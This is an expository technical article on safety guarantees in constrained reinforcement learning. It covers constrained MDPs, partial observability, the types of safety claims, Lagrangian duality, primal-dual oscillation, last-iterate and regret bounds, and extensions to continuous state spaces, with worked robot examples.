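# Safety guarantees for constrained reinforcement learning in continuous and partially observable environments

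## What is guaranteed, and under which assumptions

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent should also keep some measure of harm, such as collisions or broken rules, below a threshold. Researchers have proved for small environments that the learning settles on a good way of behaving and that the limits hold. Most of these proofs assume a finite number of states, all visible to the agent. Neither assumption holds for a robot arm or a car. How much of a proof still applies in such cases depends on what it guaranteed, and "safe" and "converges" each cover several different claims.

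### The models

A Markov decision process (MDP) can describe a delivery robot moving around an office building. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives the classic form of an MDP, which consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a transition function $T(s,a,s')$ for the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward function $R(s,a)$. If the state is the junction where the robot stands, "go east" might take it to the next junction with probability 0.9 and leave it in place with probability 0.1. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot reached the junction.

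A policy is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every state, such as "go east" at junction 3. The return is the total reward of a run. Since a run may go on forever, most of the theory multiplies a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a delivery worth 10 points counts for 9 if it comes one step from now and about 3.5 if it comes ten steps from now. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that this discounted sum equals the expected undiscounted total when the run stops with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step. Discounting is harmless for rewards but less so for accidents, because at $\gamma = 0.9$ a crash on step fifty counts for about half a percent of a crash at the start.

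A constrained MDP (CMDP) adds a cost function $c(s,a)$ and a limit $d$. The agent now looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those that satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d.$$

Suppose the robot can cross a crowded lobby, which is quick and causes two bumps per trip, or take a back corridor, which is slow and causes none. The limit is an average of one bump per trip, ignoring discounting. The best policy is to choose between the routes with a fair coin toss. An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy without randomness, but a CMDP may not, as Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) stress in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*. Half of the robot's trips then cause twice as many bumps as the limit, but the policy satisfies the constraint because only the average is limited.

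In a partially observable MDP (POMDP) the robot no longer knows which junction it is at. It receives observations, and these are unreliable: sometimes a corridor looks like a corner. A policy that reacts only to the latest observation will do the same thing in every place that looks the same, so the robot needs memory. The standard form of memory is the belief, the probability distribution over hidden states given everything observed and done so far. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the new belief is

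$$b'(s') \propto O(o \mid s',a)\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s),$$

where $O$ is the probability of the observation and the results are rescaled to sum to one.

*Class Meeting 03*, a set of robotics course notes from the University of Chicago, works through an example in which a door is either open or closed and a robot starts with a belief of 0.5 in each state. The robot's camera reads "open" with probability 0.6 when the door is open and 0.2 when it is closed. The robot does nothing and reads "open". Multiplying each belief by the probability of that reading gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 for open and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for closed, and dividing by their sum gives beliefs of 0.75 and 0.25. Next the robot pushes, which opens a closed door with probability 0.8, so the belief in "open" rises to 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.95. A second "open" reading raises it to about 0.983, according to the course solutions. The belief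 support, the set of states that are still possible, contains both "open" and "closed" throughout, so a robot that must never drive at a possibly closed door still has to wait.

A constrained POMDP is a POMDP with cost limits. In *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026) use a 7×7 grid as their test case. The agent receives one of five readings (safe, edge, near-hazard, unsafe, goal) instead of its position. It must reach the goal quickly while limiting its expected discounted number of visits to unsafe cells.

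### Four kinds of safety claim

A robot that completes 99 out of 100 runs without touching anything, but hits 100 things in the remaining run, averages one violation per run. So does a robot that hits exactly one thing in every run.

| Claim | Requirement in this example | Erratic robot | Clumsy robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | On average at most 1 violation per run | Met: 1 | Met: 1 |
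| Probability of any violation | At most 1 run in 1,000 with a violation | Failed: 10 in 1,000 | Failed: 1,000 in 1,000 |
| No violation at all | None in any run | Failed | Failed |
| Fewest norm violations | No other policy averages fewer | Failed, if a cleaner policy exists | Failed, if a cleaner policy exists |

Most of the theory concerns the expected-cost claim, largely because expected cost has the same mathematical structure as expected reward. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways of writing a safety constraint and attributes the popularity of the expected-cost form to this structure. The claim covers only average cost, so an expected-cost limit of one does not distinguish between the two robots, although most people would strongly prefer one of them in a hospital.

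The probability of any violation is never larger than the expected number of violations, so an operator who wants at most one run in 1,000 to contain a violation can limit the expected count to 0.001. Wachi and colleagues call this a conservative approximation, and it can be very conservative. The erratic robot has a 1% chance of any violation but an expected count of 1, so a count limit of 0.01 would rule it out even where a 1% chance is acceptable. The bound also requires an undiscounted count, because discounting shrinks late crashes to almost nothing. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) note that limiting the expected count is not equivalent to limiting the probability, and they extend their method to handle the probability directly.

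To rule out violations altogether, a method has to identify the safe set, the states from which some policy can stay out of danger forever. Checking only whether a violation has occurred is not enough, because a robot speeding towards a wall may already be too late to brake. Ruling out all violations usually lowers the reward. An intermediate guarantee limits the total cost of every single run. Wachi and colleagues show that this is equivalent to limiting the cost at each step to whatever remains of the run's budget.

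The fourth claim comes from machine ethics, where the constraint is a set of norms and it may be impossible to obey all of them. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, uses a theorem prover to check each action against rules with exceptions, such as a ban on proceeding at a red light together with permission to turn right when it is safe. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes an architecture by Neufeld that learns one value for expected reward and another for the expected number of violations. The agent first narrows its choice to the actions with the fewest expected violations, and only then looks at reward. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, go further and make every norm an objective of its own. (A different design, ethical embedding, merges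 the two rewards with a weight chosen so that every optimal policy is ethical.)

A guarantee of the fewest possible violations can always be met, because the agent can always choose the least bad option available. But it sets no fixed limit on violations, and the minimum might be forty. If the agent minimises the expected number of violations, the erratic and clumsy robots again score the same.

The phrase "with high probability" can also cause confusion, because in many theorems it does not refer to the share of runs that go well. The safety theorem in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guarantees, with probability at least $1-2\delta$ over the randomness of learning, that every policy the algorithm selects satisfies an expected-cost limit. With $\delta = 0.025$, there is at least a 95% chance that the algorithm selects only policies that are safe on average, but this does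 not mean that 95% of deliveries are free of collisions.

### Three questions about convergence

Some guarantees state only that the error goes to zero in the limit, which could take any amount of computation, while others bound the error after a finite amount. Kaelbling and colleagues give a finite-time bound for value iteration, which repeatedly updates an estimate of each state's value. If an update changes every state's value by less than $\varepsilon$, the resulting policy is within $2\varepsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ of optimal. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is 0.18.

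Finite-time bounds vary widely. In *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) compare how many policy-gradient evaluations various methods need to reach error $\varepsilon$. Their single-loop method needs roughly $1/\varepsilon^{3.5}$, while an earlier method has a bound of order $1/\varepsilon^{10}$. Halving the error therefore takes about 11 times as many evaluations with their method and about 1,000 times as many under the earlier method's bound.

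A safety guarantee can hold for the average of the policies produced during training without holding for each policy. Primal-dual methods alternate between improving the policy and adjusting a penalty on cost. When the penalty is low, the policy exceeds the cost limit, so the penalty rises. The policy then becomes overcautious, and the penalty falls again. This cycle can continue indefinitely. For example, if the limit is 1 and successive policies have expected costs of 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on, their average cost meets the limit exactly, but every second policy violates it.

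Many theorems cover only an average over the policies from training. They apply to a mixture policy, which stores all of those policies and draws one at random for each use. Lu and colleagues object that this takes a lot of memory and that the policy drawn may violate the constraint badly. A last-iterate guarantee covers the final policy, which is the one people deploy.

The same cancellation affects how researchers score learning. Over 100 episodes of the 2, 0, 2, 0 pattern, the violations of +1 and −1 sum to zero, but the positive ones alone sum to 50. Efroni and colleagues drew this distinction in 2020 and observed that a bound on the first sum implies nothing about the second. The second matters because driving too carefully tomorrow does not undo crashing into a wall today, as Müller, Alatur and colleagues point out in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024). They gave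 the first efficient primal-dual algorithm for which the second sum grows more slowly than the number of episodes, for finite environments.

Algorithms also differ in when their safety guarantees apply. In their survey, Wachi and colleagues mark whether each algorithm guarantees safety during training and whether it does so after convergence. Several of the most widely used expected-cost algorithms, including constrained policy optimization, have neither mark. Most of the algorithms for limits that apply at every step have both.

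*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) keeps training safe by assuming a starting policy already known to be safe, which the agent runs until its estimates are good enough to try anything else. Mestres and colleagues bound the violation at every update, but the guaranteed probability that all updates stay within the bound falls as training gets longer. For example, if each update has a failure probability of at most 0.0001, then 1,000 updates all stay within the bound with probability at least 0.9.

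### What the classical proofs assume

Each of these guarantees about an algorithm's output is conditional on the environment fitting an assumed model. If a wheel wears out and the robot starts to drift, the model may no longer fit, and the robot may crash even though the theorem is still true. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their tests on a humanoid robot and a small drone, where the implementation does not meet some assumptions of their own theorems.

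The classical proofs assume a finite number of states and actions. Value iteration loops over every state, and its stopping rule checks every state, so both require a finite number of states. Constrained MDP theory also covers infinite models, but extending the finite results to them requires new arguments. According to Routledge's contents list, Eitan Altman's standard textbook on constrained MDPs covers finite models in its first part and infinite models in its second.

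They also assume that the agent can fully observe the state. Kaelbling and colleagues write that in an MDP "there is never any uncertainty about the agent's current state".

The model, meaning the transition probabilities and costs, must be known or learnable. To be learnable, the probabilities must usually stay fixed during training, and the agent must be able to collect enough data about every relevant part of the environment. Some proofs ensure there is enough data by assuming that a run may start in any state, which is not true of a robot that always starts at its charging dock. Lu and colleagues do not need that assumption. Many expected-cost proofs also require the Slater condition, that some policy stays strictly below the cost limits.

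The costs must also be correct. If the cost function penalizes hitting shelves but omits blocking the fire exit, a robot parked in front of the fire exit satisfies every theorem above. Later mathematical analysis cannot fix this omission, and Neufeld's red-light example suggests how much can go wrong in formalizing even an ordinary traffic rule.

Real tasks violate the first two assumptions. Joint angles and speeds vary continuously, and dividing them into bins produces too many states: a six-joint arm with ten bins for each angle and ten for each speed has $10^{12}$. Sensors are noisy and objects block each other from view, so the state is rarely fully visible. Keeping the whole history is also impractical, because even in the 49-cell grid of Zaccaria and colleagues, with five readings and four moves, there are about 51 trillion possible histories after ten moves. Little work on ethical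 constraints addresses these conditions. The tables in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, a systematic review by Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), list two papers that use POMDPs and six that contain mathematical proofs. Partial observability can also make the state space continuous. The belief contains everything in the history that is useful for acting, so one can treat it as the state of a new, fully visible MDP. But the belief about a door with only two states can be any number between 0 and 1, so the new MDP has a continuous state space.

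## The proof for expected-cost constraints when states are finite and visible

The limit on expected cost has the most complete theory of the four kinds of safety claim, and a robot with a single state is enough to illustrate its proof. At every step, the robot drives either fast, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or slowly, for a reward of 0.6 and no cost. The discount factor is 0.9, and the expected discounted cost may not exceed 2.

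Since $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$, always driving fast has a value of 10 and a cost of 10, while always driving slowly has a value of 6 and a cost of 0. If the robot drives fast with probability $p$, its expected value is $6 + 4p$ and its expected cost is $10p$. The budget of 2 therefore limits it to driving fast 20% of the time, for a value of 6.8. The proof reaches the same answer by a longer method that also works for thousands of states.

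### From policies to a linear programme

Searching over policies directly is awkward because the expected return is not linear in the action probabilities. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 if it presses a button in room A and then another in room B, which opens only after the first press. One policy presses both buttons and another presses neither, so their average success rate is 1/2. If we average their action probabilities in each room, the robot presses the button in each room it enters with probability 1/2 and succeeds in only a quarter of its runs.

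The way around this is to describe a policy by where it spends its time. Its occupancy measure gives, for each state and action, the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes that action in that state:

$$\mu(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}\{s_t=s,\,a_t=a\}\Big].$$

The expected return is then $\sum \mu(s,a)\,r(s,a)$ and the expected cost is $\sum \mu(s,a)\,c(s,a)$, both linear in $\mu$. Averaging two occupancy measures therefore averages their expected returns and costs. In the average of the two occupancy measures above, the robot presses the button in room A half the time, and every visit to room B includes a press, so it succeeds in half its runs.

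Not every table of numbers is an occupancy measure. The time spent in a state must equal the time that flows into it, either from the start of the run or from other states. If $\rho(s')$ is the probability of starting in $s'$, this gives one equation per state:

$$\sum_a \mu(s',a)=\rho(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}T(s,a,s')\,\mu(s,a).$$

The constrained problem is now to maximise $\sum \mu r$ subject to these equations, $\mu \ge 0$ and $\sum \mu c \le d$. This is a linear programme, which standard solvers can solve. The solution gives the policy $\pi(a \mid s)=\mu(s,a)/\sum_{a'}\mu(s,a')$, and any choice of action will do in states that the agent never visits.

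For the one-state robot, the flow equation reduces to $\mu(\text{fast})+\mu(\text{slow})=10$, and the cost limit adds $\mu(\text{fast})\le 2$. The optimum is $\mu(\text{fast})=2$ and $\mu(\text{slow})=8$, so the robot drives fast with probability 2/10. For a building with 50 junctions and four moves at each, the problem has 200 unknowns, 50 flow equations and one cost limit.

If the model is known and small, nothing more is necessary. But an agent that is still learning the model has to solve a new programme at every episode. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) calls this highly inefficient in practice. Most modern methods instead subtract a weighted cost from the reward.

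### Duality and the size of the price

The Lagrangian adds the price to the objective:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=V_r^\pi-\lambda\,(V_c^\pi-d),$$

where $V_r^\pi$ and $V_c^\pi$ are the policy's expected return and cost. The multiplier $\lambda\ge 0$ is a charge for every unit of cost above the budget and a refund for every unit below it. (With several limits there is one multiplier for each.) For a fixed $\lambda$ the best policy solves an ordinary MDP with reward $r-\lambda c$, so any standard learning method applies.

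Strong duality means that the order of the two optimisations does not matter:

$$\max_\pi\min_{\lambda\ge0}L(\pi,\lambda)=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\max_\pi L(\pi,\lambda).$$

The left side is the original problem, because choosing the Lagrange multiplier after the policy allows an unlimited penalty for any violation. The right side is a search for a single number, the multiplier. The equality is surprising at first because $V_r^\pi$ is not concave in the policy. Lu and colleagues prove it for a version with an added entropy term. They rewrite the problem in terms of occupancy measures, which makes the objective concave and the constraints linear, then apply the standard duality theorem and translate the result back into policies.

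For the robot, $\max_\pi L$ equals $6+2\lambda+\max(0,\,4-10\lambda)$. This is 10 at $\lambda=0$ and 8 at $\lambda=1$. Its minimum is 6.8 at $\lambda=0.4$, which equals the value of the best permitted policy.

Learning algorithms also need to know how far to search for the price, and the Slater condition tells them. Let $\bar\pi$ be a policy whose cost is at least $\zeta$ below the budget, and let $V^*$ be the optimal value. At the optimal price $\lambda^*$ no policy has a Lagrangian above $V^*$, so $V_r^{\bar\pi}+\lambda^*\zeta\le V^*$, and therefore

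$$\lambda^*\le\frac{V^*-V_r^{\bar\pi}}{\zeta}.$$

Always driving slowly leaves a gap of $\zeta=2$, which gives $(6.8-6)/2=0.4$, the exact Lagrange multiplier. These values are not available in advance, so an algorithm must use a looser bound. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy has a value above 10, so the multiplier is at most $10/\zeta=5$.

The crude bound grows quickly as the gap closes. With a budget of 0.01 it is 1,000, although the true multiplier is still 0.4. With a budget of 0, no policy stays strictly below the limit, and every multiplier from 0.4 upwards is optimal. Duality still holds, because a finite linear programme needs only some policy that meets the limits. But the bound on the multiplier fails, and so do many of the convergence proofs that rely on it. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) shows that an algorithm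 can work without Slater's condition when the costs come from a fixed distribution. After $K$ episodes, both its lost reward and its total violation are of order $\sqrt K$, even if safe episodes cannot offset unsafe ones.

### Why a plain learner keeps swinging

At the right penalty of 0.4, driving fast is worth $1-0.4=0.6$ per step, the same as driving slowly. Every policy is then optimal for the penalized problem, including the one that always drives fast and uses five times the budget. At a slightly lower penalty only fast driving is optimal, and at a slightly higher one only slow driving is, so no fixed penalty makes the 20% policy the only optimal one. Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023), in *ReLOAD*, call the hope of finding the right penalty and then solving an ordinary MDP the "scalarization fallacy".

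Primal-dual methods therefore adjust the policy and the price together. With step size $\eta$, the standard updates are

$$\pi_{k+1}(a\mid s)\propto\pi_k(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\big(\eta\,Q_k(s,a)\big),$$

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\Big[\lambda_k+\eta\,(V_c^{\pi_k}-d)\Big]_{[0,\lambda_{\max}]}.$$

Here $Q_k(s,a)$ is the expected return, under the reward $r-\lambda_k c$, from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi_k$ afterwards. The bracket keeps $\lambda_k$ between 0 and $\lambda_{\max}$, which comes from the Slater bound. In the one-state example, the policy update multiplies the odds of driving fast by $e^{\eta(0.4-\lambda_k)}$. The odds stop changing only when $\lambda_k$ is 0.4, and $\lambda_k$ stops changing only when the robot drives fast 20% of the time. When one of them reaches its value, the other usually hasn't, so the first keeps changing and overshoots.

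The arithmetic is simplest if the learner immediately switches to the best action for the current Lagrange multiplier. With a step size of 0.01, driving fast raises the multiplier by 0.08 because the cost is 8 over budget, and driving slowly lowers it by 0.02 because the cost is 2 under.

| Price before the update | Policy | Cost | Value | Price after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | always fast | 10 | 10 | 0.47 |
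| 0.47 | always slow | 0 | 6 | 0.45 |
| 0.45 | always slow | 0 | 6 | 0.43 |
| 0.43 | always slow | 0 | 6 | 0.41 |
| 0.41 | always slow | 0 | 6 | 0.39 |

After five updates the learner is back where it started. Its average cost is 2 and its average value is 6.8, both exactly optimal, but none of the five policies is itself optimal. If training stops at a random moment, the learner has a one-in-five chance of deploying the policy with a cost of 10. A smaller step size keeps the Lagrange multiplier closer to 0.4 but leaves the policies just as extreme. In simulations of the standard updates, Müller and colleagues likewise found that the learning rate changed how often the policies oscillated but not the size of the oscillations.

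The classical theorem is still correct because it concerns averages. The Lagrangian is linear in the occupancy measure and in the Lagrange multiplier, so we can treat learning as a zero-sum game in which one player chooses the occupancy measure and the other chooses the multiplier. By a general result in game theory, if each player does nearly as well as its best fixed choice in hindsight, the averages of their choices approach an equilibrium, but their last choices may not.

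In a finite environment with a known model, we can solve this problem by averaging the occupancy measures and computing a single policy from the average. For the robot, this gives the 20% policy. Averaging occupancy measures is much harder with a large neural network, and Moskovitz and colleagues point out that averaging the network's parameters instead does not work. They trained a simulated walker to move while keeping its height below a limit. The learning curve looked stable when they averaged over several training runs, but within a single run the agent switched between walking normally and lying on the ground.

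### Making the final policy settle

One solution is to change the problem slightly so that each price has only one best policy. Regularised methods add two terms to the Lagrangian:

$$L_\tau(\pi,\lambda)=L(\pi,\lambda)+\tau\Big(\mathcal H(\pi)+\tfrac12\lambda^2\Big).$$

The entropy $\mathcal H(\pi)$ rewards randomness in the policy, and the $\lambda^2$ term pulls $\lambda$ towards zero. For a given $\lambda$, the robot's best policy now drives fast with probability $1/(1+e^{(\lambda-0.4)/\tau})$. This probability falls smoothly as $\lambda$ increases, whereas before it jumped from 1 to 0. With $\tau=0.1$, the process settles at $\lambda$ of about 0.535, where the robot drives fast with probability 20.5%.

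This is slightly too fast. The multiplier $\lambda$ stops changing when the excess cost equals $\tau\lambda$, which here is about 0.054. With $\tau=0.01$ the excess is only 0.004, but weaker regularisation also takes longer to damp the oscillations. In the analysis by Müller and colleagues, the distance to the regularised solution shrinks by a factor of $1-\eta\tau$ per update, up to a remaining error that grows with $\eta/\tau$. A small $\tau$ therefore requires an even smaller step size $\eta$. This is why their guarantee for the final policy, the first for a primal-dual method with any number of constraints, needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^{10}$ updates for an error of $\varepsilon$.

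ReLOAD instead uses optimism, in which each player responds to twice the current gradient minus the previous one to anticipate the opponent's next move. If the Lagrange multiplier has just fallen from 0.45 to 0.43, the policy reacts as if it were already 0.41. Moskovitz and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which one player minimises $xy$ and the other maximises it. Plain gradient steps spiral away from the solution at zero, while optimistic steps spiral into it. If only one player is optimistic, the two keep circling, so adding optimism to the multiplier alone is not enough.

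ReLOAD was an early last-iterate convergence result, but Müller and colleagues object that its proof covers an idealised algorithm whose updates cannot be computed efficiently. Lu and colleagues list its convergence rate as unspecified. Recent tabular results with explicit rates mostly build on regularisation.

### Rates when the model is known

With entropy regularisation, the Lagrange multiplier determines the policy, so the algorithm of Lu and colleagues searches for the multiplier and computes the corresponding policy at the end. In the basic version, each multiplier update requires solving a regularised MDP almost exactly, and reaching error $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ policy-gradient evaluations.

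Solving an MDP inside every update is cumbersome, so they also analyse a shortcut that makes only one policy update per update of the Lagrange multiplier. This is enough because the multiplier moves only a little each time and the previous policy is already close to the new optimum. The shortcut needs about $1/\varepsilon^5$ evaluations. If the algorithm also starts from a good policy, $n$ policy updates per multiplier update reduce this to $1/\varepsilon^{2+3/2^n}$. The exponent is 3.5 for one update, 2.75 for two and 2.375 for three, so the first few updates give most of the benefit.

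For comparison, *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) has a rate of $1/\varepsilon^6$ and assumes that a run can start in any state. Some older methods need only about $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ evaluations, but they make the same assumption, and their bounds either cover only one constraint or apply only when $\varepsilon$ is very small. The experiments in this line of work are tiny. Lu and colleagues tested their method on grids of 21 and 25 states, where it converged faster than five other methods and did not oscillate.

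### Rates when the agent learns as it goes

An online agent does not know the transition probabilities, and its mistakes during training count. Researchers measure these mistakes by strong violation, which adds up only the positive violations, and strong regret, which does the same for lost reward. Each pass through the five-update cycle above adds 8 to the strong violation, for as long as training continues. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) attributes the problem to this oscillation. When it was published, methods that solve a linear programme in each episode already had good bounds on strong regret and strong violation, but standard Lagrangian methods did not.

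| Method | Strong regret after $K$ episodes | Strong violation | Growth of the violation bound if training is 100 times longer | Covers the final policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues (2024) | $K^{0.93}$ | $K^{0.93}$ | 72-fold | Yes |
| Stradi and colleagues (2024) | $\sqrt K$ | $\sqrt K$ | 10-fold | No |
| Zuo and colleagues (2026) | $K^{5/6}$ | nearly constant | almost none | Yes |

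(The bounds leave out constants and logarithmic factors.)

The difference between these exponents matters in practice. Suppose an operator wants to guarantee that at most 1% of episodes exceed the limit by 0.1 or more. Ignoring constants, a $\sqrt K$ bound is enough after about a million episodes, and the $K^{0.93}$ bound after about $10^{42}$. Müller and colleagues did much better in simulations with five states, but they chose the step size and regularisation by experiment, because the values from their theorem would have needed very many episodes to show any benefit.

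Stradi and colleagues obtain $\sqrt K$ strong bounds with a Lagrange multiplier that takes only two values. It is zero if the current policy appears to satisfy the limit, and otherwise so high that no policy can gain by violating the limit. For the robot, a multiplier of 1 would be enough. Always driving fast then scores $10-8=2$, and no policy scores more than 6.8. Since no episode can score above the optimum, gains cannot cancel losses. The algorithm needs to know the Slater gap in advance, and its guarantee does not extend to the final policy. *An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints* (2025) has the same $\sqrt K$ strong bounds for costs drawn from a fixed distribution, but its guarantee does not cover the final policy either.

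*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) addresses safety during training with an algorithm called FlexDOME, which combines regularisation with a safety margin. In episode $k$ the agent aims for a stricter limit than the real one, and the margin shrinks like $k^{-1/6}$. Earlier work chose margins whose sum would offset the sum of all errors, which relies on cancellation across episodes. FlexDOME's margin eventually exceeds the possible error in every episode, and from then on there are no violations, so their total stops growing. In the one-state example with $\tau=0.1$, a margin of 0.06 would cover the excess of 0.054.

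The margin reduces reward by making the agent more cautious than it needs to be. It also shrinks slowly, taking 64 times as many episodes to halve, and this leads to the $K^{5/6}$ regret. The "nearly constant" violation bound can still be large, because the proof allows the worst possible violation in every episode of an opening phase, and its bound on the length of that phase contains the ninth power of the episode length. For episodes of five steps, as in the paper's experiments, this factor alone is about two million. The experiments used random environments with 20 states and multiplied the margin by $10^{-5}$ because the theoretical value was too cautious. FlexDOME kept violations near zero while competing algorithms oscillated, but these results do not show how it performs with the theorem's own settings.

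Zuo and colleagues also prove that the final policy has no violation and is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal after roughly $1/\varepsilon^4$ updates. Unlike their regret theorem, this one includes no probability of failure, so it probably assumes exact values rather than estimates. For online learning in finite environments, *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of episodes from the $1/\varepsilon^{14}$ implied by Müller and colleagues' earlier analysis to $1/\varepsilon^6$. Halving the error then takes 64 times as many episodes instead of about 16,000.

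None of these algorithms is safe from the first episode. Müller and colleagues argue that such safety is impossible without further assumptions, since an agent that knows nothing about an action can only find out that it is unsafe by trying it. A known safe starting policy solves this problem, but *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) proves that the agent loses reward if that policy's expected cost is only slightly below the limit, even if much safer policies exist that it has not yet discovered. The limit may also be unknown, as when a car enters a country with different traffic laws. Zuo and He (2025), in *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, estimate the limit from experience and still achieve $\sqrt K$ bounds, though only for the weaker measure that lets safe episodes offset unsafe ones.

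### Where the proof uses a finite table or a visible state

The linear programme has one unknown for each pair of state and action and one equation for each state, so it needs finitely many states and actions. *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations* extends it to infinitely many states that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The programme then has infinitely many unknowns, and the paper uses finite approximations to solve it.

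An agent can follow the policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ recovered from the solution only if it can observe $s$. For a robot without memory, the ratio $\mu(s,a)/\sum_{a'}\mu(s,a')$ must be equal at any two junctions that look the same. This constraint is not linear in $\mu$, so the problem is no longer a linear programme and the duality argument above fails.

The proof of strong duality requires finite and visible states because it uses the linear programme. The bound on the multiplier holds wherever duality holds and some policy strictly satisfies the constraints, since its derivation uses nothing else. The multiplier update needs only an estimate of the policy's expected cost, which an operator can obtain by running the policy and adding up the costs.

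The policy update does use the table, because it changes a separate number for each state and action. The proofs by Lu and colleagues bound the largest error over all state-action pairs. With function approximation, changing the policy in one state also changes it in others, and last-iterate proofs then have to account for the approximation error. The regularisation proofs also assume finitely many actions, because the error from the entropy term is proportional to $\tau\ln A$, where $A$ is the number of actions, and this is infinite for a continuous steering angle.

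Online learning depends most heavily on states being finite and visible. FlexDOME counts how often the agent has taken each action in each state at each step of an episode, and its uncertainty about that choice shrinks with the square root of the count. With 20 states, five actions and five steps, there are 500 counters, and each count grows quickly. In a continuous space, the agent almost never returns to exactly the same state, so nearly every counter would stay at zero or one. When the state is hidden, the agent does not know which counter to increase, so finite-window methods count short sequences of recent observations and actions instead.

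## Expected-cost constraints in continuous state spaces

A safety guarantee in a continuous state space, such as the set of positions a robot can occupy, requires three results: an optimal policy exists and duality holds, a policy with finitely many parameters can closely approximate the optimal one, and the agent can learn those parameters from data. Existence and duality hold under mild conditions, but approximation and learning require much stronger ones.

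### Existence and duality

With infinitely many actions, there may be no best policy. If a robot's reward equals its speed, and it can drive at any speed below 1 m/s but not at 1 m/s itself, then it can always earn more by driving slightly faster. The same problem arises if the robot can drive at 1 m/s but gets no reward at that speed.

Feinberg, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2018), in *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces*, exclude such cases. They assume that the available actions form a compact set, which for a range of speeds means that it is bounded and includes its endpoints. They also assume that transition probabilities change continuously with the action and that rewards never drop suddenly at a single point. Under these assumptions, there is an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. Rewards may be unbounded, as in investment problems,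 if they grow slowly enough. With a discount factor of 0.9, a bound on the rewards may grow by up to about 11% per step on average.

Hernández-Lerma and González-Hernández (2000), in *Constrained Markov control processes in Borel spaces*, extended the linear programme to Borel spaces, which include practically every continuous space an engineer would use. They gave conditions under which the constrained problem is equivalent to an infinite linear programme whose dual has the same optimal value. Under further assumptions the dual also has a solution, so optimal Lagrange multipliers for the constraints exist.

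Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) later showed more directly why finiteness is unnecessary. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* considers how the best achievable return changes with the cost limit. For the one-state robot that drives fast or slowly, the best return under a limit of $d$ is $6+0.4d$, up to $d=10$, and the slope of 0.4 is the optimal Lagrange multiplier. Strong duality follows from the Slater condition if the best return is a concave function of the limit, meaning that a limit halfway between two others allows at least the average of their best returns.

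To prove concavity, Paternain and colleagues take the best policy for each of the two budgets and average their occupancy measures. In a continuous space these measures are distributions over states and actions instead of tables, but their average is still the occupancy measure of some policy, whose return and cost are the averages of the original two. The proof does not need a finite number of states, but it requires bounded rewards and costs and compact sets of states and actions, and it assumes that a best policy exists for each budget.

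*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes from this theorem that constrained learning is no harder than ordinary reinforcement learning, apart from finding the multipliers. But each multiplier still requires solving an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in a continuous space, and Paternain and colleagues concede that this problem is intractable for general policies.

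Continuity even removes the need for random policies that complicates the finite theory. Suppose that, because of noise in the motors, the robot never has a positive probability of being at one exact point. It can then use its position in place of a random number. If it drives fast whenever the third decimal of its position is 0 or 1, it drives fast about 20% of the time. Feinberg and colleagues prove that an optimal policy without randomness exists under this condition on the noise and the starting position. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (Rozada, Ding and colleagues, 2024) proves that duality also holds when only such deterministic policies are allowed. In finite models, finding the best deterministic policy is NP-complete. However, the policy in a continuous space may be extremely irregular, and a sensor accurate to a centimetre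 cannot read the third decimal of a position in metres.

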